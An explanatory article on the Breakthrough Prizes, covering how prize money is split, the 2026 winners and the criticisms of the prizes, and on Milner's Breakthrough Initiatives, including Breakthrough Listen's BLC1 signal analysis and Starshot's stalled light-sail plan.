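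The physics committee can also give a special prize at any time, without nominations. It did so in May 2016, less than three months after the LIGO observatory announced the first detection of gravitational waves, ripples in space that Einstein's theory predicts. Caltech's *LIGO Team Awarded Special Breakthrough Prize in Fundamental Physics* describes how the committee divided the $3 million. LIGO's three founders, Ronald Drever, Kip Thorne and Rainer Weiss, shared $1 million equally, or about $333,000 each. Another 1,012 people, nearly all of them authors of the discovery paper, shared the rest:

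$2 million ÷ 1,012 ≈ $1,976 each

The Nobel Prize for the same discovery, in 2017, went to three people.

Splitting a prize equally makes less sense for bigger teams. The 2025 physics prize went to the four LHC experiments, which have more than 13,000 researchers. Equal shares would have been little more than $220 each. The foundation instead allotted $1 million each to ATLAS and CMS and $500,000 each to ALICE and LHCb, according to Breakthrough Prize's *Laureates*. After consulting the experiments' leaders, it gave all the money to a CERN charity that funds research visits by doctoral students.

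### The 2026 awards

The foundation announced six main prizes on 18 April 2026.

| Field | Winners | Work |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Life sciences | Jean Bennett, Katherine High and Albert Maguire | A treatment for inherited blindness, the first gene therapy for a genetic disease to win US approval |
| Life sciences | Stuart Orkin and Swee Lay Thein | Research behind a gene-editing treatment for two blood disorders, sickle cell disease and beta-thalassemia |
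| Life sciences | Rosa Rademakers and Bryan Traynor | The most common genetic cause of the nerve disease ALS and of frontotemporal dementia |
| Mathematics | Frank Merle | How solutions to equations for waves and fluids behave, and when they become infinite |
| Physics | The muon g-2 collaborations at CERN, Brookhaven and Fermilab | Measuring the magnetism of the muon, a heavy relative of the electron, to 127 parts per billion |
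| Physics (special prize) | David Gross | A lifetime's work, including the theory of the force that holds atomic nuclei together |

Breakthrough Prize put the 2026 prize money at $18.75 million and the total since the prizes began at more than $340 million. The 2026 figure seems to leave out the first Vera Rubin prize, $50,000 to Carolina Figueiredo of Princeton, because the other awards add up to $18.75 million.

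### Milner's case for rewarding scientists

Milner explained his reasoning in his pledge letter, *My Giving Pledge* (2013). The Giving Pledge is a public promise by very rich people to give away at least half their wealth. His biography on the Breakthrough Prize website says he joined in 2012, but the pledge's own page gives 2013, and Giving Pledge (2013) announced him as a new signatory on 10 December that year. The letter also says the life sciences prize was launched "this year".

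In the letter, Milner calls himself an investor in technology companies and scientists. "Scientific brilliance is currently under-capitalized," he writes, because the market can pay a top banker a thousand times more than a great scientist. He thinks philanthropy can correct this. He also wants scientists to have "cultural capital", meaning the power to inspire people as leading artists, media figures and athletes do. Brin made the same argument at the 2013 launch when he said, "Curing a disease should be worth more than a touchdown."

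The prizes are presented at a televised gala. Morgan Freeman has hosted it, and actors, musicians and athletes hand out the trophies. Milner told Fortune (2014) that he wanted young people to see that success in science can be rewarding both financially and socially.

The comparison with investing is limited because an investor pays before the result is known, while the prizes reward work already done. Milner's own example is Albert Einstein, whose relatives paid for his last years of schooling after his father's business failed, when he was a teenager who had not yet discovered anything. At its 2012 launch, the foundation partly answered this objection by saying that the money gives winners more freedom for future work.

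### Objections and replies

According to the Taipei Times (2014), Tao tried in person to talk Milner out of giving him the prize and suggested that a larger number of smaller prizes might do more for mathematics. "The size of the award, I think it's ridiculous," he said. Tao already had a Fields Medal, probably the best-known award in mathematics, as did Donaldson and Kontsevich.

Milner largely conceded the point. In Scientific American's *With Awards Like the Breakthrough Prize, Who Needs a Nobel?*, he said that spreading money widely "has been tried before and it works", but that he aimed to raise public awareness. The early-career awards spread some money, but they made up only about 4% of the total in 2026. Six cosmologists shared one of that year's $100,000 prizes, while Gross won $3 million, partly for a discovery that had already earned him a share of the 2004 Nobel Prize.

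Frank Wilczek, who made that discovery with Gross and shared the Nobel for it, found it "offensive" that people were trying to borrow the Nobel's prestige "or buy it", according to a Nature feature quoted in *New Nobel-exceeding cash prizes evoke mixed responses across science* (Corneliussen, 2013). In the same feature, Alexander Polyakov, who had just won $3 million himself, said that such big prizes could have a positive impact or be "very dangerous". Nature's editors, however, argued that it was better for the money and attention to go to science than elsewhere.

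The donors stopped choosing the winners after the first round, but they still decide which fields have prizes, how many there are and how large they are. One life sciences prize each year is reserved for research on Parkinson's and similar diseases.

Woit worried that the first laureates would choose others like themselves, since four of the nine worked at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton and all nine would help choose later winners. Milner admitted that no nine names would have been "a perfect set" but expected the balance to improve as more laureates joined the committee. He was largely right. Eight of the original nine are still on the physics committee, but they now make up about a quarter of it, alongside many experimental physicists and astronomers. The 2026 prize for the muon measurement, which took decades of experiments, is very different from the awards of 2012.

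Other critics said that prizes for individuals mislead the public, since most science is collective. The foundation's first award for LHC research, for 2013, went to seven leading experimentalists. Woit wrote in *Nature on the new Nobels* that some of them seemed uneasy about being paid for other people's work. But the 2025 award covered all the researchers, and The Hindu called the Nobel's limit on sharing "grossly outdated" by comparison. The criticism still applies to mathematics, where the rules normally allow only one winner. For example, the foundation's account of Merle's achievements names six mathematicians who worked with him.

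In a 2025 opinion article, *Dear Breakthrough Prize Billionaires*, the Scientific American editor Megha Satyanarayana criticised the sponsors for rewarding research at the end and urged them to fund it at the beginning instead. She pointed out that public grants had paid for much of the winning research, and that Zuckerberg and Brin had helped fund the inauguration of Donald Trump, whose administration was cutting those grants. Some of the sponsors already fund research as well as prizes. Zuckerberg and Chan founded Biohub, a biomedical research organisation, and Milner funds searches for life beyond Earth. But private donors could replace only a small part of the federal research budget, which all the Breakthrough Prize money since 2012 would cover for less than a day.

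### Have the prizes made a difference?

*Do These Glitzy New Science Prizes Actually Make Much Sense?* (2016), an article on philanthropy, concluded that the strategy had succeeded in attracting press coverage, with major newspapers reporting on the awards every year. Nobody seems to have studied whether the coverage has made the public more interested in science or led more students to choose it.

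The prizes' effect on research is also hard to show. Gary Ruvkun won a Breakthrough Prize in 2014 and a Nobel ten years later, which is some evidence of the committee's good judgement, but both prizes were for work he had done before winning either. Tao thought the prize would succeed to the extent that he and the other winners went on to make lasting discoveries.

The clearest benefits have come from money that winners passed on to others. Tao considered using some of his to help start open-access mathematics journals, and Tejinder Virdee, an LHC physicist, planned to support science in schools in sub-Saharan Africa. At CERN, the CMS experiment's $1 million share of the 2025 prize now pays for doctoral students to do research there. Blekman reports in *2026 CMS Breakthrough Prize PhD Awards* that more than 80 students applied and that the first nine chosen came from universities in countries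 including India, Iran, China and Greece.

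## What are the Breakthrough Initiatives, and what have they achieved?

The Breakthrough Initiatives are space science programmes, most of them about life beyond Earth, that Milner funds through the foundation behind the Breakthrough Prizes. The two largest are Breakthrough Listen, which searches for signals from other civilisations, and Breakthrough Starshot, which studied how to send tiny probes to the nearest stars. Milner announced $100 million for each. Listen has run for more than 11 years without detecting another civilisation. Starshot has been on hold since 2024.

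### The launch

Milner launched the Initiatives at the Royal Society in London on 20 July 2015, the anniversary of the first Moon landing. The physicist Stephen Hawking joined him and called the programmes "critically important". The other speakers included Frank Drake, who carried out the first radio search for other civilisations, and Ann Druyan, who directed the creation of the message carried by NASA's Voyager probes.

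Scientists run the searches, while Milner promotes the work and funds it from the fortune he made through DST Global. The launch statement, Breakthrough Initiatives' *Yuri Milner and Stephen Hawking Announce $100 Million Breakthrough Initiative* (2015), committed $100 million to Listen over ten years. That averages $10 million a year, which Supercluster's *What Has SETI’s Breakthrough Listen Achieved After 10 Years?* describes as far more than the field had ever had. The US Congress had cancelled NASA's search, and researchers had got by on small amounts of telescope time. Milner also said that he would keep going after the first ten years and that "this thing can go on forever," according to Inside Philanthropy's *No Aliens Yet, but Breakthrough Listen is Still Fascinating Philanthropy*.

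Milner's short book *Eureka Manifesto* (2021) explains why he funds such work. In a passage quoted by AstrotalkUK, he argues that human civilisation, unlike a company or a nation, "lacks a common mission", and that this holds back its progress and threatens its long-term survival.

### How Breakthrough Listen searches

Breakthrough Listen began by searching for radio signals with the 100-metre Green Bank Telescope in West Virginia and the 64-metre Parkes telescope in Australia, and for laser light with the Automated Planet Finder at Lick Observatory in California.

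Researchers call a sign of alien technology a technosignature. In radio searches, they mostly look for signals only a few hertz wide, because no known natural object produces anything so narrow. They also expect the frequency to drift. A transmitter on a distant planet accelerates relative to a telescope on Earth as both planets spin and orbit, and this changes the frequency the telescope receives:

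drift rate = frequency × acceleration ÷ speed of light

Phones, satellites and aircraft also produce narrow signals, and some of those drift too. To rule them out, astronomers point the telescope at a star for five minutes, then away from it for five minutes, and do this three times. A signal from the star should disappear whenever the telescope points elsewhere. Nearby interference usually enters from the side, so it shows up in both sets of observations.

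### The BLC1 signal

One signal passed this test in 2019. From 29 April to 4 May, astronomers observed Proxima Centauri, the closest star to the Sun, with the Parkes telescope for a total of 26 hours to study its flares. The Listen team searched the same observations for technosignatures.

*A radio technosignature search towards Proxima Centauri resulting in a signal-of-interest* (Smith, Price and colleagues, 2021) reports that software found 4,172,702 narrowband signals. Of these, 5,160 appeared repeatedly when the telescope pointed at Proxima and were missing when it pointed elsewhere. After the researchers inspected these by eye and checked them against registered transmitters, one remained, at 982.002 MHz. They named it BLC1, for Breakthrough Listen Candidate 1.

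BLC1 was less than 4 hertz wide, and its frequency drift changed smoothly, as it would for a transmitter on a spinning or orbiting body. It lasted about five hours, unlike any interference from satellites or aircraft the team had seen. Its frequency lies in a band reserved for aircraft navigation, and no transmitter registered within 1,000 km of Parkes used that frequency.

The observations had a weakness, however. The astronomers wanted to catch flares, so they spent 30 minutes at a time on Proxima and only five on each comparison object. Those objects were also unusually far from the star in the sky, at 13 and 46 degrees. The team calculated that interference would appear about a third as strong in the comparison observations, though still strong enough to detect.

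Sheikh, Smith and colleagues (2021) report in *Analysis of the Breakthrough Listen signal of interest blc1* that follow-up checks found the equipment had been working normally. The drift in the signal's frequency implied an acceleration of roughly 0.01 metres per second squared, about a thousandth of the acceleration of a falling object. A car or plane can accelerate that much, but not for hours. The drift of satellite signals varied too quickly to match, and no known space probe matched either. A planet orbiting Proxima could have produced a drift of about the right size, so this test did not rule out an alien transmitter.

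The decisive evidence came from signals that the software had already discarded because they also appeared when the telescope pointed away from Proxima, which meant they were human interference. Among those that began at the same time as BLC1 and drifted in proportion to it, the team found 36 that looked very similar to BLC1 and 27 mirror images that drifted in the opposite direction.

Three of the lookalikes, at about 712, 856 and 1,062 MHz, were separated from BLC1 by multiples of 2.000004 MHz, within the error of the measurements. Many electronic devices contain a clock oscillator, which keeps time by producing a steady frequency. When that frequency mixes with another signal, it creates copies at regular intervals, an effect called intermodulation. BLC1 was one of perhaps hundreds of such copies. The filter was designed to find signals that disappear when the telescope turns away from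 its target. The copies varied in strength, and BLC1 passed because it happened to be too faint to detect at those times.

The team observed Proxima again in November 2020 and in April and May 2021 and found nothing at that frequency. This is weaker evidence than the lookalike signals, because a transmitter near Proxima could have stopped. The researchers showed that the signal came from Earth without ever identifying the devices responsible.

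They turned their checks into a ten-step list for testing future candidates and recommended observing from two sites at once where possible, because local interference is unlikely to affect both.

Apart from BLC1, the observations set a limit on what could be transmitting from Proxima. Smith and colleagues calculated that they would have detected a 1.9-gigawatt narrowband signal from a transmitter broadcasting equally in all directions. A transmitter aimed at Earth would need much less power to be detected. The limit applies only to the frequencies and hours they observed.

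### What Listen has found

Listen has published a series of larger searches, none of which has led to a confirmed detection. MacMahon and Czech (2026), in *The First Decade of Breakthrough Listen*, a review by two of the programme's staff, list these among others:

| Targets | Published | Method |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 692 nearby stars | 2017 | Radio, 1.1–1.9 GHz |
| 1,327 nearby stars | 2020 | Radio, 1.10–3.45 GHz |
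| 820 nearby stars | 2023 | Machine learning applied to radio data |
| 97 nearby galaxies | 2024 | Radio |

The machine learning search found eight signals that earlier methods had missed, according to the University of Oxford (2023), but these have not led to a detection either.

At Breakthrough Listen's launch, Milner's team promised to survey the million closest stars and 100 galaxies. Listen has nearly reached the target for galaxies. For stars, it relies on MeerKAT, an array of 64 radio dishes in South Africa, where its equipment analyses data while other astronomers use the telescope. Since mid-2022 the system has made about 1.2 million usable observations, adding around 29,000 new stars a month. That probably meets the target in number, but the stars come from a list of 32 million, so they are not the million closest.

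Estimates of the number of stars searched vary widely because a radio telescope also picks up signals from stars behind its target. One Breakthrough Listen survey was thought to have covered about 288,000 catalogued stars, but a simulation of the Milky Way raised the estimate to 6.18 million, according to Space Daily's *A Breakthrough Listen survey was thought to have covered about 288,000 stars* (2026). Most of the added stars are so faint or distant that the survey would have detected only a very powerful transmitter there.

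The clearest scientific gains so far have been in other areas of astronomy. In 2017, for example, Listen's equipment at Green Bank recorded 15 fast radio bursts, which are very short, intense pulses, from a galaxy three billion light years away. The programme also makes its data and software public, so other researchers can search old observations with new methods. MacMahon and Czech count more than 200 papers in all.

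### Listen in 2025 and 2026

The original ten-year commitment ended in July 2025, but Listen continues. Its first main base was the University of California, Berkeley, which still houses its main data archive. Since 2023 its headquarters have been in Oxford's physics department, under Andrew Siemion. Supercluster reported in November 2026 that Listen was using ten telescopes on four continents. Cowing (2026) reported in *Agentic AI Joins the Search for Extraterrestrial Signals* that Listen and the SETI Institute, a research organisation in California, were also introducing AI agents into the daily search that month.

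In October 2026, MacMahon and Czech still named the Breakthrough Prize Foundation as sponsor. They describe the original $100 million as a commitment, and give no figures for the foundation's total spending or any new funding. Supercluster treats the full $100 million as spent, but cites no accounts. The number of telescopes, staff and data centres points to substantial spending.

### Breakthrough Starshot

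Milner and Hawking announced Starshot in New York on 12 April 2016, and Mark Zuckerberg joined its board. The $100 million was for research into whether the idea could work. *Planetary Society solar sails paved way for Alpha Centauri starshot* (Davis, 2016) described it as a technology grant programme. Building the system and launching a mission would have cost far more.

The plan was to attach probes weighing about a gram to reflective sails about four metres wide. A rocket would carry them into space, and lasers on the ground would then push each sail with 100 gigawatts of light, roughly the output of 100 large nuclear reactors. Light carries momentum, so it pushes on anything that reflects it:

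force = 2 × power ÷ speed of light ≈ 670 newtons

That is about the weight of an adult, acting on an object of a gram or two. After about ten minutes, the probe would be travelling at a fifth of the speed of light. Alpha Centauri, the nearest star system, is 4.37 light years away:

4.37 light years ÷ 0.2 = 21.85 years

The journey would therefore take about 22 years. The probe's signals would need another 4.37 years to reach Earth, so the first results would arrive about 26 years after launch. Proxima, the closest of the system's three stars, is 4.22 light years away. The programme also advertised a speed of 100 million miles per hour, but that is only about 15% of the speed of light, and the journey would then take around 29 years.

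### The hardest problems

No single laser could be powerful enough. Centauri Dreams' *Starshot Is a Success (Part II)* (2026) describes an array of 100 million small lasers whose light waves would have to stay in step. Researchers have kept tens of lasers in step in a laboratory. The array would also need to correct for atmospheric distortion of the beam millions of times a second, using a laser on a satellite as a reference.

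Cost is another obstacle. Scientific American's *How a Billionaire’s Plan to Reach Another Star Fell Apart* cites an estimate by Kelvin Long, an engineer who worked on the project, that lasers cost about $100 per watt and that the price would have to fall to between $0.01 and $0.05. The cost of a 100-gigawatt laser would then drop from $10 trillion to between $1 billion and $5 billion. A laser that strong would also be a weapon, so other countries would have to trust its owners.

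The sail would have to weigh about a gram, reflect nearly all the light that hit it, survive an acceleration 40,000 times that of gravity and stay centred on the beam. A team led by Harry Atwater at the California Institute of Technology identified silicon nitride as the best candidate material, but engineers have joined pieces of it only on the scale of millimetres.

Long called communication the "elephant in the room" because it received less attention than other problems. A probe weighing a few grams would have to aim a signal at Earth from more than four light years away. Mason Peck, a former NASA chief technologist who advised the project, said Milner wanted video or 4K images. Peck thought even a single yes-or-no answer, such as whether a planet's air contained a certain amount of oxygen, would be valuable.

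### Is Starshot still active?

Pete Worden, Starshot's executive director, told Scientific American by email that the programme was "on hold" and that his team was trying to hand parts of it to others. The magazine called the plan "abandoned". James Benford, who led the project's sail team, disputed this in *Starshot Is a Success (Part I)* (2026). He wrote that the project had paused in 2024 to reorganise and seek wider support, and that it had completed its first phase, which was to find out whether any problem made the idea impossible.

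The two accounts agree on most of the science. Scientific American also reported that the researchers had found no basic flaw in the plan. But Benford himself rates the proposed solutions at level 2 on engineers' nine-level scale for new technology, which means they are still concepts that need testing. Caltech and other institutions would lead the tests in a second phase if the programme resumes.

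In practice, Starshot is inactive. The latest item about the project's own work on Breakthrough Initiatives' news page, which runs to May 2025, dates from July 2017, when prototype chip-sized satellites reached orbit. The project finished a summary report in September 2023 but has not published it. Research on light sails continues elsewhere. Greenwood (2026), in *Scientific breakthrough could slash interstellar travel to 20 years*, reported a new ultrathin material in December 2026. A Seattle non-profit plans to launch a conventional probe by 2029 that would take 80,000 years to reach Alpha Centauri, according to Rabie (2026), in *This Startup Wants to Reach Alpha Centauri in 80,000 Years*.

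### How much of the $100 million did Starshot spend?

Starshot did not publish its grants, so the only figures are estimates from people who worked on it. Philip Lubin, the physicist whose proposal inspired the project, estimated that it spent about $4.5 million on some 30 contracts. "There was no $100 million," he told Scientific American. His group received grants of $116,000 and about $80,000, and colleagues in Australia received $80,000. A team at the University of Sydney that worked on keeping the sail stable received nothing.

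Benford called Lubin's total "absurd" for eight years of work by many people and put the cost of the first phase at $25 million. He counted meetings, advisers and committees as well as contracts, which may explain much of the gap. Lubin's figure averages $150,000 per contract, which is plausible given the grants he described. Even if Benford is right, Starshot spent only a quarter of what Milner had announced.

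The spending did produce research. Benford counts about 50 papers related to the project, and Zachary Manchester, who designed the chip-sized satellites, received small amounts of funding to continue his work. In 2019 he released 105 of the satellites into orbit and showed that they could communicate with one another.

### The smaller programmes

Breakthrough Watch looks for planets around nearby stars. It helped upgrade an instrument on the Very Large Telescope in Chile, which observed Alpha Centauri's two brighter stars for 100 hours in 2019. Astronomers found a weak signal from the region where a planet could have liquid water. In 2023, Breakthrough Watch also agreed to fund the second phase of TOLIMAN, a small space telescope that will search for planets in nearby star systems.

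In 2020 the Initiatives announced funding for a study of possible life in the clouds of Venus, after astronomers reported a gas there that might have come from living things. The Initiatives also run Breakthrough Discuss, a conference on life in the universe that met almost every year from 2016 to 2025.

Breakthrough Message, announced alongside Listen in 2015, was to offer $1 million in prizes for digital messages that could represent humanity to another civilisation. The organisers promised to give details later, but the competition does not appear again on the Initiatives' news page.
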